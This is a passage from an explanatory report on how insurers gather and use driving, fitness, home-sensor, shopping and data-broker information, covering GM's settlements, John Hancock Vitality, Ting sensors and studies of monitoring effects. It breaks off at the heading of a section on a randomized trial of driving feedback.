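- Within 180 days it must delete the driving data it has kept, apart from limited internal uses, unless customers expressly agree otherwise.
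- It must ask LexisNexis and Verisk to delete theirs.
- It must run a privacy program that assesses the risks of collecting data through OnStar, and report the assessments to the state.

The case was also California's first under its data minimization rule, which limits companies to the data they reasonably need for their original purpose in collecting it. GM appeared to have kept every driving record since 2016. Its internal policy required written risk assessments, but it could not find one covering the original decision to sell to the brokers. No Californian seems to have paid a higher premium because of the sales, so the case shows that a state can penalize the sale of driving data without proving that it cost drivers money.

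The largest settlement came in October 2026, when GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia, about 11 times what it reportedly earned from LexisNexis and Verisk. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the states alleged GM had promised not to give insurers data without consent, then signed contracts showing that the brokers planned to do so. Under the settlement, GM must obtain express consent before collecting or sharing driving and location data, and must limit what it collects. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors* adds that GM must train and oversee dealers, where most of the trouble began, and must have its privacy program assessed regularly by people inside and outside the company.

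GM did not admit wrongdoing in the states' case. A spokesperson told Reuters that the settlement reinforced steps GM had already taken, and that the company was committed to being clear about the information it uses and the choices customers have, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026).

### Tracking code in phone apps

Insurers can also learn how people drive from their phones, without data from their cars. App developers often use ready-made code from other companies, called software development kits. If a user lets an app read the phone's location, a kit in that app may be able to read it too and send it to the company that wrote the kit.

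In January 2025, Texas sued Allstate and its data subsidiary, Arity, over a kit of this kind. The state alleged that Arity paid developers to put its code in apps such as Life360, which families use to track each other's location, and GasBuddy, which finds cheap fuel. According to Texas, the code collected location and motion-sensor readings from the phones of more than 45 million Americans. Arity allegedly combined these with names, phone numbers and other details from the app companies to identify each phone's owner. The state claimed that Allstate used the results in its own pricing and that Arity sold them to other insurers.

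Allstate replied that Arity collects data only after consumers consent, through a simple and transparent process that complies with the law. The dispute is largely about what users agreed to. Someone who turns on location access to find a gas station has allowed the app to know where they are, but Texas argued that they had not knowingly allowed an insurer to keep a record of how they drive.

If the state's account is right, accuracy is also a concern. Customers of insurers' own programs can usually correct a mislabeled trip, but a person who has never heard of Arity has no reason to look for one. Phone users have brought similar claims against both companies in federal court in Illinois.

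### Other cases and other carmakers

GM's settlements with governments did not end the private lawsuits against it. Drivers' class actions, consolidated in federal court, cover about 16 million people. They had produced no settlement by around mid-2026, according to *GM OnStar Data Privacy Lawsuits & $12.75M CA Settlement* from OpenClassActions, a site that tracks such cases. The drivers also dispute the accuracy of the data, which the government settlements largely did not address. Arkansas and Texas had their own suits against GM under way in May 2026, according to White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors*.

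Other carmakers besides GM also supplied Verisk. In July 2024 Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey told the FTC that Hyundai had shared data from 1.7 million cars for about $1 million, or about 61 cents a car, and that Honda had shared data from 97,000 cars for $25,920, or about 27 cents a car. In April 2025 a Toyota owner sued Toyota, an affiliated data company and Progressive, alleging that he discovered while applying for a policy online that Progressive already had his driving data.

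The orders against GM do not bind these other companies or stop insurers from buying driving data elsewhere. Michigan's insurance regulator told Michigan Public that insurers there may use third-party data in the models that set their rates.

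## What do life and health insurers do with fitness trackers?

Insurers usually get fitness data more openly than they got GM's driving records. For years, life and health insurers have run programs that customers join, connecting a watch or phone to earn rewards for walking, sleeping well or seeing a doctor. Insurers could also use tracker data to price a new policy when someone applies, or to help manage a patient's care, but these uses are still mostly limited to trials and early offers. US law bars health insurers from setting premiums by how healthy a person is.

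### How John Hancock Vitality works

The best-known American program is Vitality, which the life insurer John Hancock has offered since 2015. In 2018 the company announced that all its life policies would include it. The chief executive said this would "leave the old way of doing business behind", according to Vitality Group's *John Hancock Leaves Traditional Life Insurance Model Behind*. Customers do not have to take part, however, as John Hancock confirmed in its 2025 FAQ.

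The program has two versions. Vitality GO is free and offers perks such as discounts on wearables and healthy food, but it doesn't affect the premium. Vitality PLUS can cut the premium by up to 25% compared with the same policy without it, according to John Hancock. PLUS costs $2 a month on a one-person permanent policy, which can last for life. Term policies, which last a set number of years, include PLUS in the price.

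PLUS members fill in a health questionnaire, then earn points for activities such as workouts, sleep, meditation, checkups and buying healthy food. Each year's points determine their status (Bronze, Silver, Gold or Platinum), and a member's status determines how much the company credits to the policy's cash value, the savings that build up inside a permanent policy. John Hancock explains that these credits may lower the premium or help the savings grow. On some policies, members can increase the death benefit instead.

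Points are only a rough measure of health. Members can earn some by reading wellness articles, according to the American Hospital Association's *Now You Can Share Fitbit Data to Save on Life Insurance*. Those who meet a weekly exercise target can spin a virtual wheel for a chance to win more. Platinum members are probably healthier than Bronze members on average, but their higher status also partly reflects enthusiasm for the app and, slightly, luck.

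In 2025 John Hancock advertised that 89% of members had saved on premiums over the lifetime of their policy. According to the footnote, this counts registered PLUS members who had reached Silver or better at least once, so someone who reached Silver only in the first of ten years would count. The figure also excludes terminated policies, so it omits people who gave up their cover, perhaps because the savings disappointed them.

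### What a missed target costs

On a permanent policy that would cost $2,000 a year without PLUS, a member who earned the full 25% would save $500, or $476 after the $24 annual fee. A member who earned no savings would pay $2,024. The savings also depend on the customer's age at purchase, underwriting status and type of policy, so customers can learn little from the advertised maximum about how much they would save in a Silver year.

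John Hancock's "$25" Apple Watch can cost the member much more than that. The member must sign an installment agreement for the full retail price and pays $25 plus tax at the start. The payments over the next two years depend on how many workouts the member records. A day with 10,000 to 14,999 steps counts as a standard workout, and a day with 15,000 or more counts as an advanced one. Members can also qualify by calories burned or heart rate, and the step targets are lower from age 71.

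Suppose the watch costs $409 before tax. After an initial payment of $25, the remaining $384 is split into 24 monthly payments of $16. A member who exercises enough every month pays nothing more, and one who never exercises pays the full $16 every month. A member who breaks an ankle could owe money while recovering, unless the company makes an exception.

### The promise about risk class

John Hancock promised in its 2025 FAQ that it would "never" use a member's Vitality status, or any information given to Vitality, to change that person's risk class. A customer who later stops exercising may lose the discount but will stay in the original risk class.

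The promise applies to people who already have a policy and does not address later applications for a second one. The company also said that it would not use the data "as the sole basis" for refusing to reinstate a policy, so it could still use the data as one reason among several. In Vitality Group's *John Hancock's Bargain*, a company executive said that the data also helped to keep the program "priced accurately". The insurer could do that by adjusting future discounts based on all members' records, without moving anyone to a different class.

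Two members in the same risk class can still pay different prices for the same cover, such as $1,524 and $2,024 in the example above. John Hancock has ruled out using the program to reclassify existing customers, but does use it to set premiums.

### Discovery and its partners

The South African insurer Discovery built the Vitality platform and also runs it in the UK. The Hong Kong insurer AIA launched its own version with Discovery in 2013, according to (Re)in Asia's *Wearables data a valuable complement*.

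Discovery reports that its most engaged life insurance customers have a 73% lower risk of death than its insured population as a whole. Budhraja (2026), in *Health Insurance Is Copying Auto Telematics*, points out that this figure compares people who chose to engage with people who did not. Budhraja writes for Sahha, a company that verifies activity for such programs, so he has little commercial reason to play down their benefits.

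A Swiss Re estimate cited by (Re)in Asia suggests that much of that 73% comes from healthy people being keener to join. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, calculated that a well-run program could improve deaths and lapses across a term life product by up to 3.8% if 40% of customers engaged. If engagement itself cut a person's risk of death by 73%, the same 40% would reduce deaths by about 29%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

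Discovery's program may be more valuable for keeping customers. When a customer stops paying, the policy lapses and the insurer loses premiums it was counting on to recover the cost of selling the policy. Discovery says members with Gold and Diamond status lapse up to 67% less often than those who do not engage with the program. This figure has the same selection problem, since people who plan to keep a policy have more reason to collect its rewards. Still, an insurer can profit from attracting healthy, loyal customers even if the program does not improve anyone's health.

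### Could a step count set the price?

Life insurers may take health into account when they accept and price applicants. Many already ask for medical histories and blood tests, so they have to consider whether tracker data would add anything to these.

In 2025 the reinsurer Munich Re and the analytics company Klarity published a study suggesting that it would. According to Insurance Journal, they used data from UK Biobank, a research project that has followed more than 500,000 volunteers for over a decade. Not all of those volunteers necessarily wore trackers. The researchers looked at daily steps, inactive minutes, vigorous movement, average heart rate and sleep duration.

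People who walked at least 7,000 steps a day had a significantly lower risk of death, whatever their age, body mass index (BMI) or smoking status. Smokers who walked that much had a lower risk than non-smokers who took fewer than 5,000 steps, and obese people who walked that much had a lower risk than inactive people of normal weight.

If these results hold up among insurance applicants, the usual method of charging every smoker more than every non-smoker overcharges active smokers relative to inactive non-smokers. Tracker data might also help people whom insurers now turn away, although Insurance Journal notes that it could prevent others from getting coverage.

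The smoking result does not mean that walking cancels out the harm of smoking. Testing that would require comparing smokers and non-smokers who walk the same amount. The least active group probably also includes people who walk little because they are already ill. Step count is still a valid predictor in that case, but an insurer may already know about the illness from the medical questionnaire. The useful test is how much step count improves a prediction that already includes the applicant's medical records.

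Biobank's volunteers also had no financial stake in their step counts. Insurance applicants would, and some might walk more for a month or lend their watch to a fitter relative. The link between steps and survival would then weaken. Actuaries distrust gym membership as a sign of health for the same reason.

### What reinsurers think trackers add

Reinsurers are interested but cautious. Natalie Kelly of Swiss Re told (Re)in Asia that wearable data has "some predictive power", especially for heart health. However, trackers cannot easily show whether someone has an existing disease or was recently in hospital, which are among the first things an underwriter wants to know. Activity is also a poor guide to weight. (Re)in Asia puts the correlation between activity and BMI at about 20%, so activity accounts for only about 4% of the variation in BMI.

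Scores from different fitness trackers are hard to compare because each manufacturer uses its own method to turn sensor readings into a score, and often does not disclose it. Two applicants with identical habits might therefore get different scores because they bought different watches. An insurer that wanted to use these scores would have to check them for each device, and again whenever a manufacturer changed its software.

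Insurers may also learn little from people who volunteer their tracker data. Jeff Cook of Verisk, one of the two brokers that bought GM's driving data, expects that the people most willing to share will mostly be healthy, and says insurers are already good at pricing healthy people. Insurers could learn more by requiring the data from everyone, but many applicants have none to give. *Is digital health data accurate enough for insurers?* (Balboa, 2022) reports that 40% of UK consumers owned a wearable in 2022, and Budhraja puts the figure for American adults at 46%.

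Life insurers also have less chance to correct a price than car insurers, which can adjust it at renewal, often within a year. A life insurer may fix its price for decades, so a few months of step counts at age 35 would have to help predict the risk of death at 55. Daisy Qi Dong of the insurance technology company bolttech told (Re)in Asia that reliable data for new risk factors takes time to build up.

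AIA has gone further than most insurers. In a trial on more than 10,000 people whom its underwriters had already assessed by traditional means, an algorithm using wearable data reached the same decision in 85% of cases. AIA called the trial successful, but the match rate is hard to interpret. If the underwriters had accepted 85% of applicants on standard terms, an algorithm that accepted everyone on those terms would have matched them just as often. The match rate also doesn't show whether the algorithm or the underwriters were right in the other 15% of cases, which only later deaths and claims could reveal. The result is more encouraging for speed and cost, because an algorithm that usually matches underwriters' decisions could spare many applicants a blood test.

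In 2021 the reinsurer RGA wrote that wearable data was "not yet widely or confidently used" to assess risk in underwriting. Budhraja finds that this was still broadly true in September 2026, when insurers' programs gave rewards but did not use tracker data to decide whom to accept or which class to put them in.

### Health insurers pay for steps

American health insurers also reward activity, often through employers. UnitedHealthcare Rewards, which began in 2023, pays members up to $1,000 a year if their employer buys that option. Members can earn money for walking 5,000 steps a day, being active for 15 minutes, tracking their sleep for 14 nights, or completing a health survey or screening. They can use their own watch or a phone.

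The company's earlier program, Motion, set a target of nearly 12,000 steps. Far more people can reach the new target of 5,000, but the least active group in the Munich Re study was people who took fewer than 5,000 steps. A program with such a low target will pay many members for walking they already did. UnitedHealthcare claimed that Motion saved about $222 per member a year in healthcare costs, but randomized trials of workplace wellness programs have generally found no such savings.

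These programs do not always last. Aetna launched Attain with Apple in 2019 and said it would not use the data for underwriting, premiums or coverage decisions. It closed the program in February 2023.

Newer offers come from Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. In 2025 one such insurer, Essence Healthcare, began giving eligible members a free Oura ring, which tracks sleep and activity, and the subscription it needs.

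Insurers hope that devices like these will eventually help with care management, which means helping people with health problems stay well and out of hospital. For example, a tracker might alert a nurse when a patient with heart failure suddenly becomes much less active. The data has to reach someone who can act on it, and John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says it usually doesn't because doctors have no good way to bring it into their daily work (Olsen, 2026, *Physicians' wearable data use hampered by reimbursement, workflow barriers*). Payment is another obstacle.

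The people who might benefit most are also less likely to have a device. A survey by the research firm Rock Health found that owners tend to be healthier and wealthier than other people, according to *More Americans own wearables, connected health devices* (Olsen, 2026). Free devices like Essence's address the cost, but members still have to wear them.

John Hancock tries to prevent expensive illness in a different way, by subsidizing a blood test that screens for many cancers. It pays the full cost for eligible members with at least $500,000 of life cover and half for those with less. The larger subsidy makes commercial sense because the company loses more when a customer with a large policy dies early. The company warns that the test can miss cancers and raise false alarms.

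### Are health insurers copying car insurers?

In August 2026 two sociologists, Andrea Becker and Paul Kamuf, argued in the health news outlet STAT that health insurers are adopting the methods of car insurance. KFF Health News' *Viewpoints* (2026) summarizes their concern as insurers treating human bodies like cars. According to Budhraja, Becker and Kamuf describe a progression in which insurers track behavior, score it, reward people for good behavior and eventually charge them for bad behavior. They cite John Hancock and UnitedHealthcare alongside car insurance programs such as Progressive's Snapshot, and conclude that the model "is not a health strategy and it is not sound policy".

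They make the same criticism of the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, with which insurers have been seeking common ground. In September 2026 health insurers planned to tell the movement's summit that they were partners in making patients healthier and care more affordable (Owens, 2026, *Insurers make their case before MAHA*).

Progressive's move from discounts to surcharges is a precedent for that prediction. A health insurer could not simply do the same, because the Affordable Care Act does not allow premiums to depend on a person's health. Premiums can vary by a few factors, such as age, location and tobacco use, but not by steps or sleep.

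That protection is weaker than it may seem, because employers can still link money to health. Federal rules let a workplace program tie a reward worth up to 30% of the cost of coverage to a health outcome. If coverage costs $9,000 a year, an employee who earns the reward could end up $2,700 better off than a colleague on the same plan who doesn't. The colleague might reasonably see the difference as a penalty.

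Phone makers' rules also make it harder for fitness data to reach insurers the way GM's driving data did. Apple lets an app use health data to provide a benefit such as a lower insurance premium only if the company providing the benefit submits the app itself and does not share the data with a third party. Google's policy for its health data service bans selling the data to data brokers but does not mention insurance. Apple and Google can change these rules.

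The comparison with car insurance fits life insurance better than health insurance, because a life insurer may lawfully charge more for poor health. The main obstacle to using tracker data this way is doubt about the data, and promises like John Hancock's are another. Better evidence could remove the doubt, and an insurer could leave such a promise out of future policies.

The main safeguard against health insurers using tracker data to set rates or refuse cover is a law that Congress could repeal. The Conversation's *Could your Fitbit data be used to deny you health insurance?* raises the question of whether insurers would then request this data from applicants, and notes that up to half of Americans have a condition that insurers could use to exclude them. Insurers that run reward programs would find this change easier because they already have the apps and many customers who are used to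 sharing their data.

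## What do insurers learn from connected homes and purchase records?

Home insurers give customers sensors mainly to prevent leaks and fires. Some contracts also let insurers use the data in pricing, but there is little public evidence that they do. Shopping has more clearly affected insurance prices in Britain, where two supermarkets have based insurance discounts on loyalty-card records. American life insurers often check which prescriptions an applicant has filled, but there is little evidence that they use ordinary shopping records to set prices.

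### What home sensors detect and send

The simplest water sensor sits on the floor near a boiler or washing machine and alerts the owner's phone when it gets wet. A more advanced kind fits onto the main supply pipe and monitors all the water entering the home. One example, Flo by Moen, runs 24 hours a day, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Beyond Smart*. If a pipe bursts while the owners are away, this kind of device can shut off the water before the damage spreads. It needs a detailed record of water use to tell a leak from a long shower, and that record could also show when people get up or go on vacation.

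Ting, an electrical sensor made by Whisker Labs, plugs into an ordinary outlet. It is designed to detect the tiny sparks that damaged wires, loose connections and faulty appliances give off, usually for weeks or months before a fire. State Farm says the device does most of the analysis itself and sends extra signal data to Whisker Labs when it detects a possible hazard. Ting has no microphone, camera or motion detector.

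A connected smoke alarm sounds in the house and also sends an alert to the owner's phone, and sometimes to a monitoring company. Security systems combine door and window contacts, motion detectors and cameras. Their logs can show much more about daily life, such as when residents leave for work and go to bed.

### What insurers offer and what they get back

The share of insurers using connected home devices rose from 10% in 2018 to 20% in 2021, according to Actuarial Review's *Getting Personal*. Insurers almost always pay for the devices, said Roel Peeters, founder of Roost, which runs such device programs for about two dozen insurers. Customers sometimes want free security cameras, while insurers would rather give them water sensors.

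Three American programs have quite different terms:

| Program | What the customer gets | What the insurer can receive | Uses the terms mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm with Ting | Free sensor and up to $1,000 toward repairs | Counts of power problems and summaries of fire hazards | Fire prevention |
| Chubb with Ting | Free sensor and three years of service | The customer's Ting data | Testing the technology, and "underwriting" for possible future products |
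| State Farm with ADT | Discounts on leak-detection equipment and monitoring | Account details and system data, but no audio or video | Discounts, rates and other terms, and research on claims, pricing and underwriting |

State Farm's Ting program is the clearest example of an insurer using a device for prevention. If the sensor finds a hazard, Whisker Labs contacts the customer and, if necessary, arranges an electrician. State Farm's *Help guard your home from electrical fires* describes customers who found a faulty cabinet light and a sparking water heater this way. State Farm said in an earlier FAQ that taking part would not affect coverage and that it offered no premium discount on top of the free service.

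Chubb launched its program in November 2025 (Chubb, 2025), with terms that give it more freedom to use the data. The participant agreement, published by Whisker Labs, lets Chubb keep the data it has already collected after a customer leaves. If Chubb stops paying after three years and the customer takes over the bill, Chubb continues to receive data unless the customer leaves the program.

The security company ADT asks for the broadest permission. Customers in its State Farm program agree that ADT may share their data to help determine "any discounts, rates, or other terms". They can withdraw this consent only by telephone, and changing their general data-sharing preference online does not withdraw it. Customers who withdraw it are removed from the program, though they can still monitor their own sensors for free.

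These contracts show what an insurer may do, which can be much more than it actually does. The clearest link between home sensors and price is a discount for having them. Actuarial Review reported that Hippo, an American home insurer, offered up to 25% off to customers who used both self-monitoring and professional monitoring. This kind of discount rewards customers for using the equipment, whatever it records. Amica has also signed an agreement to encourage the use of leak detectors, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Moen Signs Strategic Agreement With Amica Insurance*.

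Vendors hope that insurers will go further and price homes on the sensor readings. Peeters complained that an insurer without sensors is "rating a black box", because it can see a house only from the outside. In 2021 he expected to have the necessary actuarial data within 12 to 18 months. Roost's sensors had already found about five times as many leaks as customers claimed for. If an insurer used this information at renewal, a homeowner could pay more because of a small leak they had fixed at their own expense. There is no good public evidence that insurers do this. In a 2018 survey by the Insurance Research Council, an industry research group, 58% said they would refuse to share home data if they learned that it might raise their insurance costs.

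Sensor data could also matter in a disputed claim. Many home policies cover a burst pipe but exclude a slow leak, so a record of water dripping for six weeks could help an insurer refuse to pay. Sensor data could also help a homeowner prove that a pipe burst overnight. The terms of the three programs do not mention using data this way, although ADT's permission for "other internal business purposes" may be broad enough to allow it.

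### Do home sensors reduce losses?

The data broker LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2020), working with the maker of Flo, compared claims from 2,306 homes in the year before and the year after they installed the device. Water claims fell by 96%, while claims from similar homes without the device rose by 10%. The average severity of claims in the Flo homes also fell, by 72%.

The comparison homes matched the Flo homes in location, price and size but not in claims history, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Smart technology could be the key to preventing water claims* (2020). The Flo homes had far more severe losses before installation, and LexisNexis suggested that these losses had prompted the owners to buy the device.

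That could explain much of the fall. Moen says that one home in six has a claim for water damage or freezing over ten years, or about one in 60 each year. Suppose 1,000 households buy a device that does nothing, and 100 of them buy it because they have just had a claim. If the other 900 have claims at the average rate, the group makes about 115 claims in the year before installation. If all 1,000 have claims at the average rate the following year, they make about 17, which is 85% fewer.

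A shutoff valve very probably prevents some damage, since it stops the water. But the study cannot show how much, and the 96% figure is not a sound basis for a discount.

Whisker Labs' *Methodology and results from a study on the efficacy and ROI* takes a better approach to evaluating Ting by following the same homes over time, which avoids comparing people who accept a sensor with people who don't. The company carried out the study with an analytics firm and the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body. The homes had 433 fire claims across 1.1 million home-years. The claim rate fell from 0.61 per 1,000 homes a year at the start to 0.22 in the third year, a drop of about 63%. The study estimates the avoided claims at $81 per home a year.

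The researchers did not have claims data from before installation, so they estimated the starting rate from the first months of monitoring. They also assumed that the homes observed in the third year were similar to those in the first. That may not be true if customers with older or riskier homes were more likely to leave.

Even the starting rate was less than half the national average, which the study puts at about one fire claim for every 700 homes a year. Either the homes were already unusually safe, or the sensors prevented many fires almost immediately. Ting found a large share of its hazards in the first 49 days, which gives the second explanation some support.

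The size of the drop is also suspicious. Insurers often do not record what started a fire, so the study counted many kinds of non-catastrophic fire claims, probably including some for fires that an electrical sensor cannot predict, such as those from a pan left on the stove. Ting alone could have cut the total by 63% only if electrical faults caused at least 63% of the fires. State Farm estimates that about 24,000 homes have electrical fires each year, while American fire departments respond to more than 300,000 home fires. Many of the others are small kitchen fires that never lead to a claim, but the gap is still very large.

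Whisker Labs had earlier said that Ting prevented four out of five electrical fires, and insurers repeated the figure in their publicity. SlashGear's *This Small Plug-In Gadget Was Made To Save Your Home* notes that there is little truly independent evidence about the device. A large insurer could produce such evidence by offering free sensors to a random half of 200,000 homes. At the national rate, the other half would have about 143 fire claims a year, enough to detect a drop near 63%.

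### Sharing groceries for a reward

Some customers share their shopping records knowingly. Members of John Hancock's Vitality program can save money on qualifying healthy food, and buying fresh produce also earns points that can lower a PLUS member's life insurance premium. John Hancock's description of the benefit gives no percentage or annual limit for the savings, only that they depend on qualifying purchases and may vary with the program's terms. Grocery purchases have only a slight effect on the premium, and members can earn points by walking instead.

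British supermarkets have linked shopping to insurance more directly. Insurance Journal's *UK Supermarkets Analyze Customers’ Shopping Habits to Price Insurance Products* (2017) reported that Tesco was using data from its Clubcard loyalty program to offer up to 25% off car, home and pet insurance. Sainsbury's offered cheaper car insurance to people who shopped at regular times, because it believed they plan ahead and so drive more carefully. It also gave pet-food buyers up to 12.5% off pet insurance.

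Neither Tesco nor Sainsbury's gave figures on how well shopping predicts claims, though the theory about careful shoppers is plausible. A nurse on rotating shifts may shop at odd hours and still drive safely. Tesco said it allowed for such cases by combining several kinds of data, so that a taxi driver who often bought fuel at night would not lose out for that reason alone. Sainsbury's said it looked at general patterns of "anonymized" purchases, not individual items.

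Both companies said they used the data only to lower prices. But as with driving discounts, customers who don't qualify may pay more. Paul Bernal, a privacy expert at the University of East Anglia, pointed out that people could miss a discount without realizing it. He also doubted that most shoppers understood what they had agreed to when they signed up for a loyalty card.

Tesco still sees this data as an advantage. In Insurance Post's *How Tesco is using Clubcard data to shake-up insurance*, its insurance chief, Craig Bundell, described information about shopping habits as central to his plans. According to its current *Insurance Privacy Policy*, the company uses Clubcard data to score customers and choose which offers to send them. It also collects data from the wider Tesco Group for several purposes, including to "validate the price we are offering". Which?'s *Tesco Bank car insurance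 review* confirms that Clubcard members can get discounts, but it is not clear how much Tesco now bases prices on what customers buy, rather than just giving discounts for holding a card.

### What data brokers sell

Insurers can also buy personal information from data brokers without asking the people it describes. In 2018, ProPublica's *Health Insurers Are Vacuuming Up Details About You* described how American health insurers were doing this. One broker, LexisNexis, was using 442 non-medical attributes to predict a person's medical costs, emergency room visits and motivation to stay healthy. Its sources included property records, bankruptcies and criminal records. The company said that people who moved to smaller homes tended to have higher healthcare costs.

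Other datasets covered purchases and hobbies. A former Aetna analyst said that the insurer had obtained a broker's data on millions of people, including their magazine subscriptions and whether they owned a gun, and merged it with their medical claims. An earlier study by the analytics company SAS found that television watching and mail-order purchases helped predict healthcare costs. These predictions are inferred data, meaning facts or scores that a model computes and the person never supplied. Some inferences were crude; one model treated women who bought plus-size clothes as at risk of depression.

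The companies denied using any of this to set premiums. Aetna said it used the data to find members who might need help, such as those likely to return to the hospital. LexisNexis said its contracts prohibited using its scores in pricing, but would not show ProPublica a contract. It also cited three federal laws that it said would prevent such use, then backed down when the reporter pointed out that they did not seem to apply. Milliman, a large actuarial firm, was testing the scores, and an employee said of pricing that "there could be an opportunity".

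ProPublica found no insurer that had raised anyone's premium because of a lifestyle score. The Affordable Care Act made this difficult for most individual health plans, although short-term plans could still reject sick applicants.

A health insurer can still profit from such data without changing its prices, by trying to attract healthier customers. ProPublica described an insurer that held square dances to appeal to active older people, and another accused of putting its enrollment office on the third floor of a building with no elevator. Lifestyle data could let an insurer do the same thing less visibly, by advertising only to people who seem likely to be healthy.

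### Life insurance without a medical exam

Life insurance applicants have traditionally had a medical exam, often with blood and urine tests, and waited weeks for a decision. For applicants who seem low-risk, accelerated underwriting replaces the exam with outside records and a model.

The applicant answers health questions and authorizes the insurer to check other sources. The insurer orders records such as a prescription history, a driving record and a credit-based insurance score, which uses borrowing and repayment history to predict insurance losses. A model then estimates the applicant's risk. The insurer can offer a policy within minutes if the risk is low, but usually asks for a medical exam if it is high or unclear.

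Prescription records are useful to insurers because they can reveal an illness that the applicant forgot or chose not to mention. Insulin, for example, almost always indicates diabetes. Other drugs are harder to interpret. Doctors prescribe propranolol for high blood pressure, but also for migraine and stage fright. The records can also miss an illness, since someone who has avoided doctors for ten years has no prescriptions and may look healthy when a blood test might have shown otherwise.

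The best public evidence on what data insurers use is NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, based on a survey that 14 states conducted in 2023. The survey counts ordinary statistical models as machine learning, so it covers much more than the newest technology. Twenty-nine insurers were already using models to approve or deny applications automatically. About 48 insurers answered the questions about data for pricing and underwriting, and about 92 answered the questions about marketing.

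| Type of data | Insurers using it in pricing or underwriting models | Insurers using it in marketing models |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, including prescriptions | 41 | 7 |
| Demographic | 24 | 42 |
| Driving behavior | 21 | 5 |
| Credit-based insurance scores | 20 | 0 |
| Public records | 15 | 16 |
| Online media, including online purchases | 0 | 19 |

Nearly all the insurers that used medical data got at least some of it from outside the company. "Driving behavior" mostly seems to mean official records of violations, because insurers named state motor vehicle departments among their suppliers and none of the insurers used telematics.

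None of the life insurers in the regulators' survey reported using web searches, online purchases or social media to price or underwrite policies. This contrasts with claims from the technology industry, such as an InsuranceNewsNet article that lists social media among the data sources underwriters increasingly use with customers' approval. The article also covers other kinds of insurance, so both accounts could be accurate, but the survey is better evidence about life insurers because regulators questioned the companies directly.

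The survey does not rule out every use of shopping data. Its definition mentions online purchases but not loyalty cards, and it excluded simple scorecards that assign fixed points to each characteristic. Six insurers used other "non-traditional" data, and another six used some type of non-credit score. The answers are more than three years old. Still, if many life insurers had been using shopping records to set prices in 2023, the survey should have found at least a few.

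Pharmacy purchases therefore matter most to a life insurer. People's other shopping is more likely to affect which advertisements they see. The 19 insurers that used online media for marketing were doing a more sophisticated version of what the health insurer did with the tennis magazine's mailing list.

Applicants may struggle to find out what an insurer knows about them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives them rights over some outside records, such as credit reports. Gaffney's *Life Insurance AI/ML Survey Results* (2023), a presentation by Vermont's insurance commissioner, reports that for data the act does not cover, fewer than half of insurers had a process for telling applicants how they used it in pricing and underwriting, and fewer than half let applicants correct it. Most insurers (74 of 94) let applicants contest an unfavorable decision, but that right is less useful to applicants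 who do not know which record led to the decision.

Guidance from NAIC (2024) suggests that state regulators ask life insurers how they test their models for accuracy, how applicants can correct mistakes in outside data, and what happens to the data after underwriting.

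## Does being monitored make people safer or healthier?

Monitoring seems to make people drive more carefully, at least while it lasts. Paying people to walk gets some of them to walk more, usually for a few months. However, large randomized trials of workplace wellness programs have found no savings on healthcare. Insurers' own figures tend to look much better because they compare people who joined a program with people who didn't, and those who join are often already careful or fit.

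### Longer lives among Vitality members

In 2018 John Hancock said that people with Vitality policies around the world lived 13 to 21 years longer than other insured people and had 30% lower hospital costs. Lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life on average, so if Vitality caused the whole difference in lifespan, it would add more years than never smoking does. The lifespan figure must also be a projection from death rates, because Vitality was only about 20 years old and few members could have lived out their lives in the program.

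A large gap of this kind can appear even if the program has no effect. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 fit customers, of whom 2 in 1,000 die each year, and 10,000 unfit customers, of whom 6 in 1,000 die. Half of the fit customers join a step program, but only a tenth of the unfit ones do, and nobody walks more as a result. The 6,000 members then have 16 deaths a year (2.7 per 1,000), and the other 14,000 customers have 64 (4.6 per 1,000). The members' death rate is 42% lower only because a larger share of them were fit when they joined.

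Illness can widen the gap in death rates between active and inactive customers. Someone who develops heart failure may stop recording workouts months before they die, so the insurer counts the death among its inactive customers.

Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same people as monitoring starts or stops. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, but not of changes that happen at the same time, such as a New Year's resolution. A randomized trial is better, because people are assigned to the program by chance and the groups start out similar.

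### When the device comes out of the car

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million customers of a large American car insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months. Those who did got an average discount of 4.6% for joining, and their driving score then affected their price at renewal. About 10% to 20% of new customers completed the program.

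Monitoring ended after that first period, so the economists could compare each monitored driver's liability claims during monitoring with the same driver's claims afterwards. After subtracting any change among unmonitored customers over the same months, they found that claims were 23% lower during monitoring. The average driver had used the device for only 142 days, so the economists estimate that a full six months of monitoring would lower claims by about 30%.

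They could also separate changes in driving from differences in who joined. In the first six months, monitored drivers made about 14 fewer claims per 1,000 drivers than unmonitored people with similar cars, records and other rating factors. That gap shrank by about 9 claims when monitoring ended, so that part probably reflects more careful driving. The other 5 reflect the kind of person who joined. A simple comparison of participants with everyone else would have overstated the program's effect by more than half.

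The scores also helped identify riskier drivers. A driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims in the six months after the device was removed.

The study shows that these customers became riskier once monitoring stopped. It doesn't show whether they ended up better or worse drivers than when they joined, because the insurer had no record of their earlier driving. The customers had also volunteered to be monitored, and Jin and Vasserman warn that people who declined may be less able to change how they drive.

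The economists then used a market model to estimate who gained. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of their work, puts the total gain to customers and insurers at about $13 per driver a year. Roughly two-thirds came from safer driving, and the rest from prices that matched risk more closely. The insurer's profit rose and its rivals' profits fell. Because no competitor knew the scores, the insurer could offer a safe driver a lower price than anyone else and still earn a higher margin.

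With the most profitable pricing, the total gain would have been about $21, because larger sign-up discounts would have attracted more drivers, but the insurer would have kept more of the savings at renewal. The model also implies that the average customer would pay $93 to avoid being monitored, whether for privacy or because careful driving takes effort. That helps explain why so few joined.

### A randomized trial of driving feedback

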